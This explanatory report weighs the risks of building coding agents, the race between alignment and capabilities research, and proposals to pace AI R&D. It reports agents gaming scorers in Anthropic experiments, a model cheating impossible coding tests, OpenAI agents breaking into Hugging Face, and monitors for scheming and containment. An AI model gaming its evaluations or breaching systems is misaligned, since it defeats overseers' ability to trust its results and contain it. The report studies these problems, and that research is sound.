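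It is hard to tell, even afterwards, how much a piece of work changed the pace. Conjecture thought the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting had held progress back drastically. Christiano disagreed, because he thought the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect. If so, publishing the idea earlier would have done little to speed progress, because the models it needed did not yet exist.

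Individual contributions are also very uneven. In one online discussion, a participant with no inside knowledge guessed that the pace of AI progress would halve if the 100 most important researchers left, though the number might be anywhere from 25 to 1,000. If those 100 people contributed equally, each would account for 0.5% of the field's progress, or 44 hours a year. With 25 people it would be about a week each, and with 1,000 about four hours. These are guesses, but even four hours is about fifteen times the contribution of the average researcher in the example.

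The table applies the same risk of 2 percentage points per lost year to contributions of different sizes. The example in the last row comes from an expert consulted by 80,000 Hours, who thought someone with such an insight should probably not reveal it to their employer.

| Contribution | Time gained | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One year's work by an average researcher, 80% replaced | 17.5 minutes | 1 in 1.5 million |
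| One year's work by a company with 1% of progress, 80% replaced | 17.5 hours | 1 in 25,000 |
| Releasing ChatGPT, Christiano's estimate | 1–4 weeks | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 650 |
| Releasing ChatGPT, his critic's estimate | 8–16 weeks | 1 in 325 to 1 in 160 |
| An insight that brings AGI six months closer | 6 months | 1 in 100 |

Few engineers will ever have an insight that speeds up progress by six months, but these rare cases can account for most of the average effect. An engineer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having one during the year adds a 1 in a million risk through that chance alone, which is more than an average researcher adds through all their ordinary work. Talented people therefore have less reason than most to assume that others would replace them.

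### Influence, skills and career advice

Working at an AI company may also give an engineer influence over it. Suppose an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a decision, and the change would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that lowers the risk by 1 in a million, which is more than the average researcher's work adds to it. A little influence can therefore offset a small acceleration, but employees can easily overestimate their influence.

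80,000 Hours put the question to 22 people with a range of views and published the 11 replies it received, apparently written before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The expert who gave the figure of 1/6,000 thought taking such a job would probably do much more good than harm, because people worried about AI could learn from other parts of the field, reach senior positions and shape what their colleagues consider acceptable. The expert warned that the argument does not apply to large companies or funders, because their share of progress is not tiny.

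Another expert favoured early-career jobs at AI companies as a way to build skills, even for people who think capabilities work is quite harmful. But the expert advised against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity unless the applicant strongly trusts the company, because these jobs can speed up capabilities a great deal and teach little of use for safety research. This fits the calculation, since someone who raises a billion dollars affects the pace much more than a junior programmer.

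The experts opposed to capabilities work gave little weight to the size of one person's contribution. One wrote that nobody had a plan for surviving AGI, so publishing advances or attracting new companies to the field was unacceptable. That expert still considered it acceptable to work at companies that keep their research secret and do not push the frontier. Another argued that a talented person who moves from capabilities to safety both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. A third thought that conscientious people could influence the field's culture by refusing to do capabilities work, and that taking the job would undermine this influence.

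Several experts worried that someone who joins an AI company to learn may make friends there, come to admire the technology and end up dismissing the danger without having heard a good argument for doing so. They recommended keeping friends who worry about AI, spending part of one's career elsewhere and not relying on the salary. One suggested that employees spend at least 95% of their working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning the company's decisions, since criticism from a strong performer is taken more seriously.

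The case for learning on the job has weakened since these replies. Skills gained in 2023 could be useful for many years of safety research, but if AI companies automate most of their own research by the end of the decade, an engineer who starts now will have much less time to use what they learn. One critic of these jobs argues that leading companies hire so selectively that anyone they accept is already good enough to do useful research elsewhere. The critic also doubts that new employees can steer a company, because access to important information and decisions depends on seniority.

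80,000 Hours has also become more cautious. In May 2024 it revised its 2023 career review because events had made it more concerned about working for these companies, as Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* According to the review, the vast majority of jobs there, including many outside research and engineering, probably speed up AI progress. 80,000 Hours still considers such a job the best option for some people, but warns that some roles might be "extremely harmful" and that employees must be willing to leave.

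The advice therefore depends heavily on the role. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains Joe Carlsmith's decision in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Carlsmith supports restraint on capabilities but thought this job might be the best available way to make AI safer. An engineer who improves Claude's coding also contributes to Anthropic's revenue, but has a weaker claim to be making AI safer. To justify the job on safety grounds, that engineer would have to point to influence, skills or donations that outweigh the time lost, and explain why a job in safety research would not provide them too.

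## Whether automated coding helps alignment research keep up

Alignment researchers use the same coding agents as capabilities researchers, and people who build the agents often cite this to defend their work. The defence holds only if alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research. If both speed up equally, dangerous systems arrive with the same amount of alignment research done and less time for everything else.

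### A race between two dates

Suppose that without automation, dangerous AI would arrive in 10 years and researchers would need 12 years to learn how to make it safe. If automation makes capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives in 3.3 years and the safety methods are ready in 6. If the speed-ups are swapped, dangerous AI arrives in 5 years and the methods are ready in 4.

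Let *D* be the years until dangerous AI and *S* the years until adequate alignment, both at the old pace. If capabilities research becomes *x* times as fast and alignment research *y* times as fast, alignment finishes first when:

*S* ÷ *y* < *D* ÷ *x*, which is the same as *y* ÷ *x* > *S* ÷ *D*

In the example, *S* ÷ *D* is 1.2, so alignment research finishes first only if its speed-up is more than 1.2 times that of capabilities research. Equal speed-ups never change which finishes first, but a larger speed-up for capabilities research can. Suppose adequate alignment were 8 years away instead. Without automation, it would come two years before dangerous AI. If automation made capabilities research 3 times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, it would come eight months after.

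When each speed-up begins also matters. Suppose capabilities research becomes ten times as fast after four years. Its remaining six years of work then take about seven months, and dangerous AI arrives after 4.6 years. If alignment research also becomes ten times as fast, it finishes first only if its speed-up begins at least 81 days before the capabilities speed-up. If its speed-up begins two years after the capabilities speed-up, it finishes two years after dangerous AI arrives.

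This model treats adequate alignment as a fixed amount of work, although more capable systems may need better methods. It also treats the two fields as independent, although alignment researchers need capable models to study. Finally, it assumes that automation can shorten all the work. Suppose 3 of the 12 years consist of steps that nobody can speed up, such as long chains of sequential research. To finish before dangerous AI arrives in 3.3 years, researchers would then have to do the other 9 years of work 27 times as fast.

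### Which parts of alignment research get faster

Much of an alignment project is ordinary engineering. Suppose a researcher wants to detect when a model is lying by examining its internal computations, an approach called interpretability. A coding agent can collect thousands of true and false statements, record the model's internal activity as it processes them, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. Agents can also build simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior, run a model through them, and search the transcripts for signs of it.

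The researcher still has to decide whether lying about simple facts is the right thing to study. Someone also has to judge whether the classifier detects dishonesty or only something that occurred alongside it in the experiment, such as unusual wording. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which do not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because an expert's approval is poor evidence that such work is correct.

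Capabilities research has more tasks with clearly measurable results than alignment research does. A researcher who changes a training method can see whether a benchmark score went up. Alignment researchers want to know whether a very capable system would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they cannot safely give it that chance. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the system they care about.

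People in the field disagree about how much this limits the speed-up. One participant in an online discussion thought that agents could make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast if they were cheap and quick enough and could do week-long programming projects, even if they had no interesting ideas of their own. Another replied that even routine experiments depend on conceptual work, because researchers often fail to measure what they think they are measuring. If that is right, agents will increase the number of experiments much more than the knowledge gained from them.

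### A forecast for ten areas of research

One forecaster predicts, after about a week's work, that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. The forecaster rated five areas of each kind of research on seven factors and combined the ratings into a score out of 10 for how much each area would gain from automation. They based the ratings on their own judgement, averaged with the ratings of several AI models.

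| Area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Training after the main run | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| Control (preventing harm from misaligned systems) | Safety | 5.78 |
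| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Algorithms for the main training run | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Oversight of systems more capable than people | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The two factors with the most weight favour different fields. Capabilities researchers get much clearer feedback on whether an idea worked, while safety researchers depend less on scarce computing power, so extra labour helps them more. A little more than doubling the weight on computing power would make the two averages equal. The forecast therefore depends on how much researchers can achieve without more chips, an unsettled question that the feedback models of AI progress also depend on.

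Feedback accounts for almost all of the difference. If safety research had feedback as good as that in capabilities research, its average would rise to 6.39. The forecaster therefore recommends turning more safety problems into ones with a measurable score, for instance by training small models to misbehave so that researchers can test ways to detect and correct the misbehavior. Other remedies include writing detailed research proposals that agents can carry out, publishing notes and failed experiments as training data, and reserving part of companies' computing power for automated safety research.

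The forecaster also suggests that a company could spend a month using each new model only for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. In the example above, where both fields become ten times as fast, alignment research needed a head start of 81 days. A month would have provided more than a third of that.

### What automated alignment researchers achieved in 2026

Two experiments at Anthropic show how well agents can do alignment research when there is a score to aim at. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

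PGR = (result of the method − result of the weak model) ÷ (result of the strong model trained on correct answers − result of the weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. On a task of predicting which chat responses people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

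The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another successful method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects that it adapted the method badly, so the result is weak evidence against the method. But it shows that a high score on small models may not carry over to production models such as Sonnet 4.

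The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding task, they were supposed to judge programs using the weak model's labels, but they ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing measures on which agents can improve their scores without cheating.

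In the second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026). For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several safety benchmarks and rejected any method that made it significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

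The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (exploiting flawed goals) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still helped on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every failure, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, and five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training.

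A smaller study in the same paper is the most relevant to future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison is biased in Sonnet 5's favour because it was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

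A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, and none of the methods the team reported came from those attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. This is reassuring about these agents, but they were not trying hard to avoid detection. Another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

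Both teams chose alignment problems that resemble capabilities research in having a number to improve and giving quick results. Researchers could use much the same set-up to look for ways to make models more capable by replacing the safety benchmarks with capability ones. So although the experiments show that alignment research can gain a great deal from automation, they don't show whether it gains more than capabilities research does. Chen and colleagues worry that it may gain less. The worst failures may appear only when agents work on a task for days, in which case each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes.

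### Adding up the evidence that a system is safe

Before a company releases a new system or lets it do research, someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of how dangerous it is. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the hardest tasks to automate, because the pieces of evidence may share a hidden flaw.

Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that a system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and would have succeeded or failed together, they count as only one study, and the probability is still 33%. Agents could produce hundreds of such studies in a week, but agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

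Human researchers also make correlated mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by agents to be harder to catch. Training on people's approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. They already claim success too readily. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

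In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, an error might be discovered only after a company had released a dangerous system. This is a strong argument against letting agents make the final judgement, but a much weaker one against using them for the experiments. But if people make that judgement, the time they need to read and assess the results limits how fast alignment research can go.

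### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

Differential acceleration means speeding up safety-relevant work more than the work that creates the danger. In 2026, researchers debated whether to pursue it by training AI to be better at conceptual alignment research.

The case for automating alignment research starts from how little time there may be. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that making superintelligence safe might take an enormous amount of work in very little time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what it would take to hand nearly all of that work to AI. The systems would need sound judgement on messy questions whose answers can't be checked with a test. Companies have less reason to train this skill than coding, so by default it may arrive late.

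Redwood Research wants to hand over safety work to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. If a weaker system reasons well about alignment, a company can stop there instead of building a stronger and more dangerous one. Redwood also expects safety work to benefit more from extra labour, relative to computing power, than capabilities work does, which would help alignment keep up as AI labour becomes abundant. It still calls a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

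Wei Dai proposes a different benefit in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. AI systems with good strategic judgement might recognise that continuing to improve themselves is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. Dai notes that the plan could backfire if the systems are misaligned.

Critics doubt that anyone can improve these skills separately, because weak reasoning about questions without a checkable answer also holds back AI R&D. Better reasoning might therefore speed up capabilities just as much. One critic cites chain-of-thought prompting, a modest technique that led to reasoning models. Faster progress would also hurt safety projects that mainly need time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their chips. The same critic adds that competence may not be the main obstacle, since nobody should hand alignment research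 to a system they cannot trust.

A researcher who works on this kind of training replied that improvements from a specific dataset usually don't spread far. Someone could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making it better at debating ethics in general. Companies also already spend so much on AI R&D skills that any accidental contribution from outsiders would be small. The researcher was more worried about skills that companies aren't trying to train but that would help a system take over, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it.

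The reply is more convincing for new training data than for new training techniques, because a company can apply a successful technique to any subject. There is also some evidence that conceptual reasoning differs from general capability. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of how well models judge philosophical arguments, keep their beliefs consistent and reason about decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100, though perfect performance would score only about 91. At three companies, the model that did best on many other benchmarks was not the company's best on this one.

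But scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of slowing, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the largest of the three tests to start becoming too easy in about a year. If models are improving this quickly anyway, a special effort to speed them up may gain only a few months. In the race model, those months can still decide the outcome, but only if the effort doesn't bring dangerous AI forward by as much.

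Dan H, a researcher, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who claim to improve safety more than capabilities should support the claim with measurements, because intuitions about deep learning are unreliable. A direct test for conceptual reasoning would be to train a model on it and measure how much the model's performance at AI R&D changes.

### When alignment work speeds up capabilities

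The same standard applies to alignment research, which can also make AI products more useful. Several of the failures in Chen and colleagues' experiment are commercial problems as well as safety problems. A business is more likely to let an agent handle its email if hidden instructions can't hijack the agent, and a coding agent is more useful if it doesn't cheat on tests. More useful products bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and research. Some critics add that safety teams make AI companies look responsible, which helps the companies recruit idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules.

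One reply is that companies would fix these problems anyway because their customers complain about them. Redwood Research expects companies to have strong incentives to solve alignment problems that are obvious and get in the way of automated research. If so, alignment researchers' work on these problems does less good as well as less harm. For example, if a company would have made its agents resist hijacking within months, an alignment researcher who does it first adds little safety.

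A better reply is to choose safety problems that customers rarely notice, such as preventing models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, or detecting a system that hides its goals. Solving these would do little for sales, so companies are less likely to solve them in time without extra help.

Researchers could also check for side effects more carefully. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model less capable, but did not check for methods that made it more capable. In a test of differential progress, researchers would report both effects.

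In the race model, alignment work that also brings dangerous AI forward still helps if it brings adequate alignment forward by more. Paul Christiano's guess, mentioned earlier, is that a month of extra capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of extra safety research does good. If so, the standard is stricter, and the work has to advance alignment by more than ten times as much as it advances capabilities.

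### What a skilled engineer could work on

Alignment research is a small field, so each researcher makes up a larger share of it. In the earlier estimate, a year's work by one of 6,000 AI researchers moved the field forward by 17.5 minutes. If 5% of those researchers work on safety, there are 300 of them. With the same replacement rate of 80%, a year's work by one of them moves alignment research forward by 5.8 hours.

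The table compares four choices, using these figures and some further invented ones:

- The alignment researcher accidentally advances capabilities by a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, as Christiano guessed.
- The tool builder makes all safety researchers 2% more productive for a year, but capabilities researchers also adopt the tool and become 0.5% more productive.
- The engineer working on general coding agents moves capabilities forward as much as an average researcher does, and alignment half as much. (The speed-ups of 3 and 2 in the race model have the same proportion, since they add two years of capabilities progress and one year of alignment progress to each year.)

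The last column applies Christiano's tenfold weight to capabilities progress.

| Choice for one year | Alignment sooner by | Capabilities sooner by | Net gain for alignment | Net gain if capabilities count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct alignment work | 5.8 hours | 2 minutes | 5.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Tools for safety researchers | 35 hours | 9 hours | 26 hours | −53 hours |
| General coding agents | 9 minutes | 17.5 minutes | −9 minutes | −2.8 hours |
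| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, an engineer who builds coding agents sets alignment back by 9 minutes if they would otherwise have done something unrelated, and forgoes 5.8 hours of alignment progress if they would otherwise have done alignment research. Unless capabilities progress does much more harm than alignment progress does good, the main downside of working on coding agents is the alignment work that the engineer doesn't do.

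That conclusion holds up fairly well when the figures change. The gain from direct alignment work would still be about an hour and a half if safety organisations could replace 95% of the engineer's work, and 35 minutes if the engineer were only a tenth as productive as the average safety researcher. The comparison fails for someone who can't get a job in alignment research, or whose work there would be useless.

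Tools for safety researchers could do the most good, but they are also the riskiest choice in the table. If capabilities researchers also gained the full 2%, the tool would not help alignment keep up with capabilities at all. If capabilities progress counts tenfold, their gain has to stay below 0.2% for the tool to help. A tool that speeds up any machine-learning experiment would almost certainly exceed that limit, but a collection of realistic tests for hidden goals might not, because it is of little use to someone trying to raise a benchmark score.

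Automation also changes which alignment work is worth an engineer's time. An engineer who mainly implements other people's experiments now competes with agents that cost $4 to $22 an hour. But agents need measures that they can't cheat, and both teams at Anthropic put a great deal of work into building such measures. Engineers have to secure the test environment, find the shortcuts that agents exploit and check whether a good score reflects good research. Mechanize's engineers do similar work when they write graders for coding tasks, so someone who can build training environments for coding agents already has many of the skills to build tests for alignment research.

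## How the use of AI in AI development could be restricted

An engineer can decline to build coding agents, but only companies and governments can restrict how AI companies use them. Millions of people already work with these agents, and nobody can withdraw the models that people have downloaded. "Avoiding" the automation of software engineering can therefore no longer mean preventing it altogether. It can mean four narrower things:

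| Restraint | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to build coding agents | One engineer's or company's contribution | Use of existing agents and everyone else's work on new ones |
| Limiting their use inside AI companies | Some or all AI-assisted capabilities research | Ordinary software development |
| Slowing the training of stronger models | Larger or more frequent training runs | Research with existing models |
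| Reserving early access for safety work | Capabilities research with the newest model, for a fixed time | Safety research with that model, and all research with older ones |

### One ability, two uses

Restricting the use of AI in AI development is difficult mainly because ordinary software engineering and AI R&D require the same skills. An agent that can find out why a payroll program is slow can also find out why a training run is slow. A model that refused all machine-learning work could not help a hospital train a system to read X-rays, and would be useless to most alignment researchers. Researchers could also easily get around the refusals by splitting a project into tasks that don't individually look like work on advanced AI, such as loading data faster or multiplying matrices more efficiently.

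Restricting who uses a model, and where, is easier. OpenAI's Codex alone had 20 million weekly users in August 2026, and no regulator could check what they were all building. But only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Their researchers work on company systems that can record who ran an agent, on which code and with how many chips. A rule for only these companies would also let other businesses keep their coding tools, so it would cost the economy much less than a rule for everyone.

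Such a rule would have to cover outside access as well. If a company released a new model but kept its own researchers from using it, a rival could buy access and use it for capabilities research the same day.

Someone also has to decide which internal uses to restrict. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The share of code that AI writes is a poor test, since it is already above 90% at Anthropic. A better test might be which decisions AI agents make themselves. An agent that fixes a bug a person assigned is doing routine work, while one that, without approval, chooses experiments, runs them and changes the next model's training is close to full recursive self-improvement.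 Much of the current work at leading companies falls between these cases, so companies and regulators would often disagree about how to classify it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tried to define a warning level in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

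People disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. In August the company estimated that the acceleration was less than a doubling. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no. On 2 November, shortly before its stock-market debut, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra concluded from METR's new assessment that it already had. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company did, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

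These last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This is sensible for a warning, since benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders cannot check the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

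According to Zinner, once Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to search for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. These measures could expose sabotage, but none of them limits how quickly Anthropic automates its research. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

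### From a conditional pause to a 14-day wait

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By September, Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down, as Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

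Support for a slowdown also grew at OpenAI. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

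Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have studied those problems. They can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom also thinks time becomes more valuable as researchers get closer to the system they need to make safe.

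His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This step needs government support, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

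Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

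In October Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. But on 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced some limited steps that Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models' capabilities, though safety and security researchers can use it immediately.

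Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is reserving early access for safety work, but it still builds and sells coding agents.

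### How much time a waiting period gains

The Straits Times points out in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the wait of 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waits of 60 and 14 days in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

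In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) reaches a similar verdict by assuming that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that AI by 84 days in total, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one. Häggström wants companies to stop the race rather than slow it slightly.

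Neither length comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results, each additional day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a wait of about six months would gain a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule that would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI R&D. At the same rate, that would gain about a year and a half, though two results are a weak basis for this extrapolation.

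Shorter delays are still useful. If each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, as in the earlier example, 126 days would lower it by about 0.7 points and 37 days by about 0.2. But all frontier AI companies would have to wait, and they would have to use the delay as well as any other preparation time.

### Checking compliance

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to enforce a waiting period:

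1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves versions of it, known as checkpoints. It sends an outside auditor a hash of each one it might want to use, which is a short code computed from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight would change the code.
2. For a fixed number of days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though it may continue training it. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
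3. After the wait, staff may use the checkpoint for other work. In an emergency, the auditor can release a particular checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

The proposal lets training continue because a ban would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. A ban would also create an overhang, because algorithms would keep improving while training was paused.

A hash can show that a company is using the model it tested, but it cannot rule out that someone is also using a model the company never registered. To rule that out, an auditor needs records of what ran on the company's chips, or people inside the company who would notice. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR employees now have this kind of access at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

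The exception for safety work is harder to police. An agent that fixes a bug in the training code for a safety experiment may also speed up the next capabilities experiment. Evaluators would need to know what the agent worked on and which teams used the result.

Other proposals focus on measurement. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants outside organisations to prepare for a pause by tracking AI progress, the automation of AI R&D, and how companies divide their computing power. Automation is probably the hardest of these to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company's pace of progress has only about doubled. Useful reports would therefore have to cover which research tasks agents complete alone and which decisions people still make. Total computing power is hard to hide from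 someone inside the company, but a company could misreport how it is divided by labelling ordinary research as safety work.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some of this information secret, since it could help their rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions from METR's report. Companies could report such details confidentially to a regulator, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

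### Bills in the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what they would require of developers:

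- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

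Requiring approval before release would not by itself stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one. A limit on capability growth would address this directly, but the government would need a reliable way to measure capability. Models increasingly score near the maximum on existing benchmarks, and a company close to its limit would have a reason to make its models look weaker.

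A waiting period is easier to write into law, because regulators only have to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last one. But it doesn't limit the size of each improvement, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger ones.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that combines several of these ideas. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and capability thresholds that a company could pass only if its safety measures had kept up. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further, and thinks companies that comply should still be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing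 the Frontier Essay*.

Chan and Huamani report that President Trump's administration has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) thinks this could revive stalled legislation, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But if Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two thirds of each chamber required to override him.

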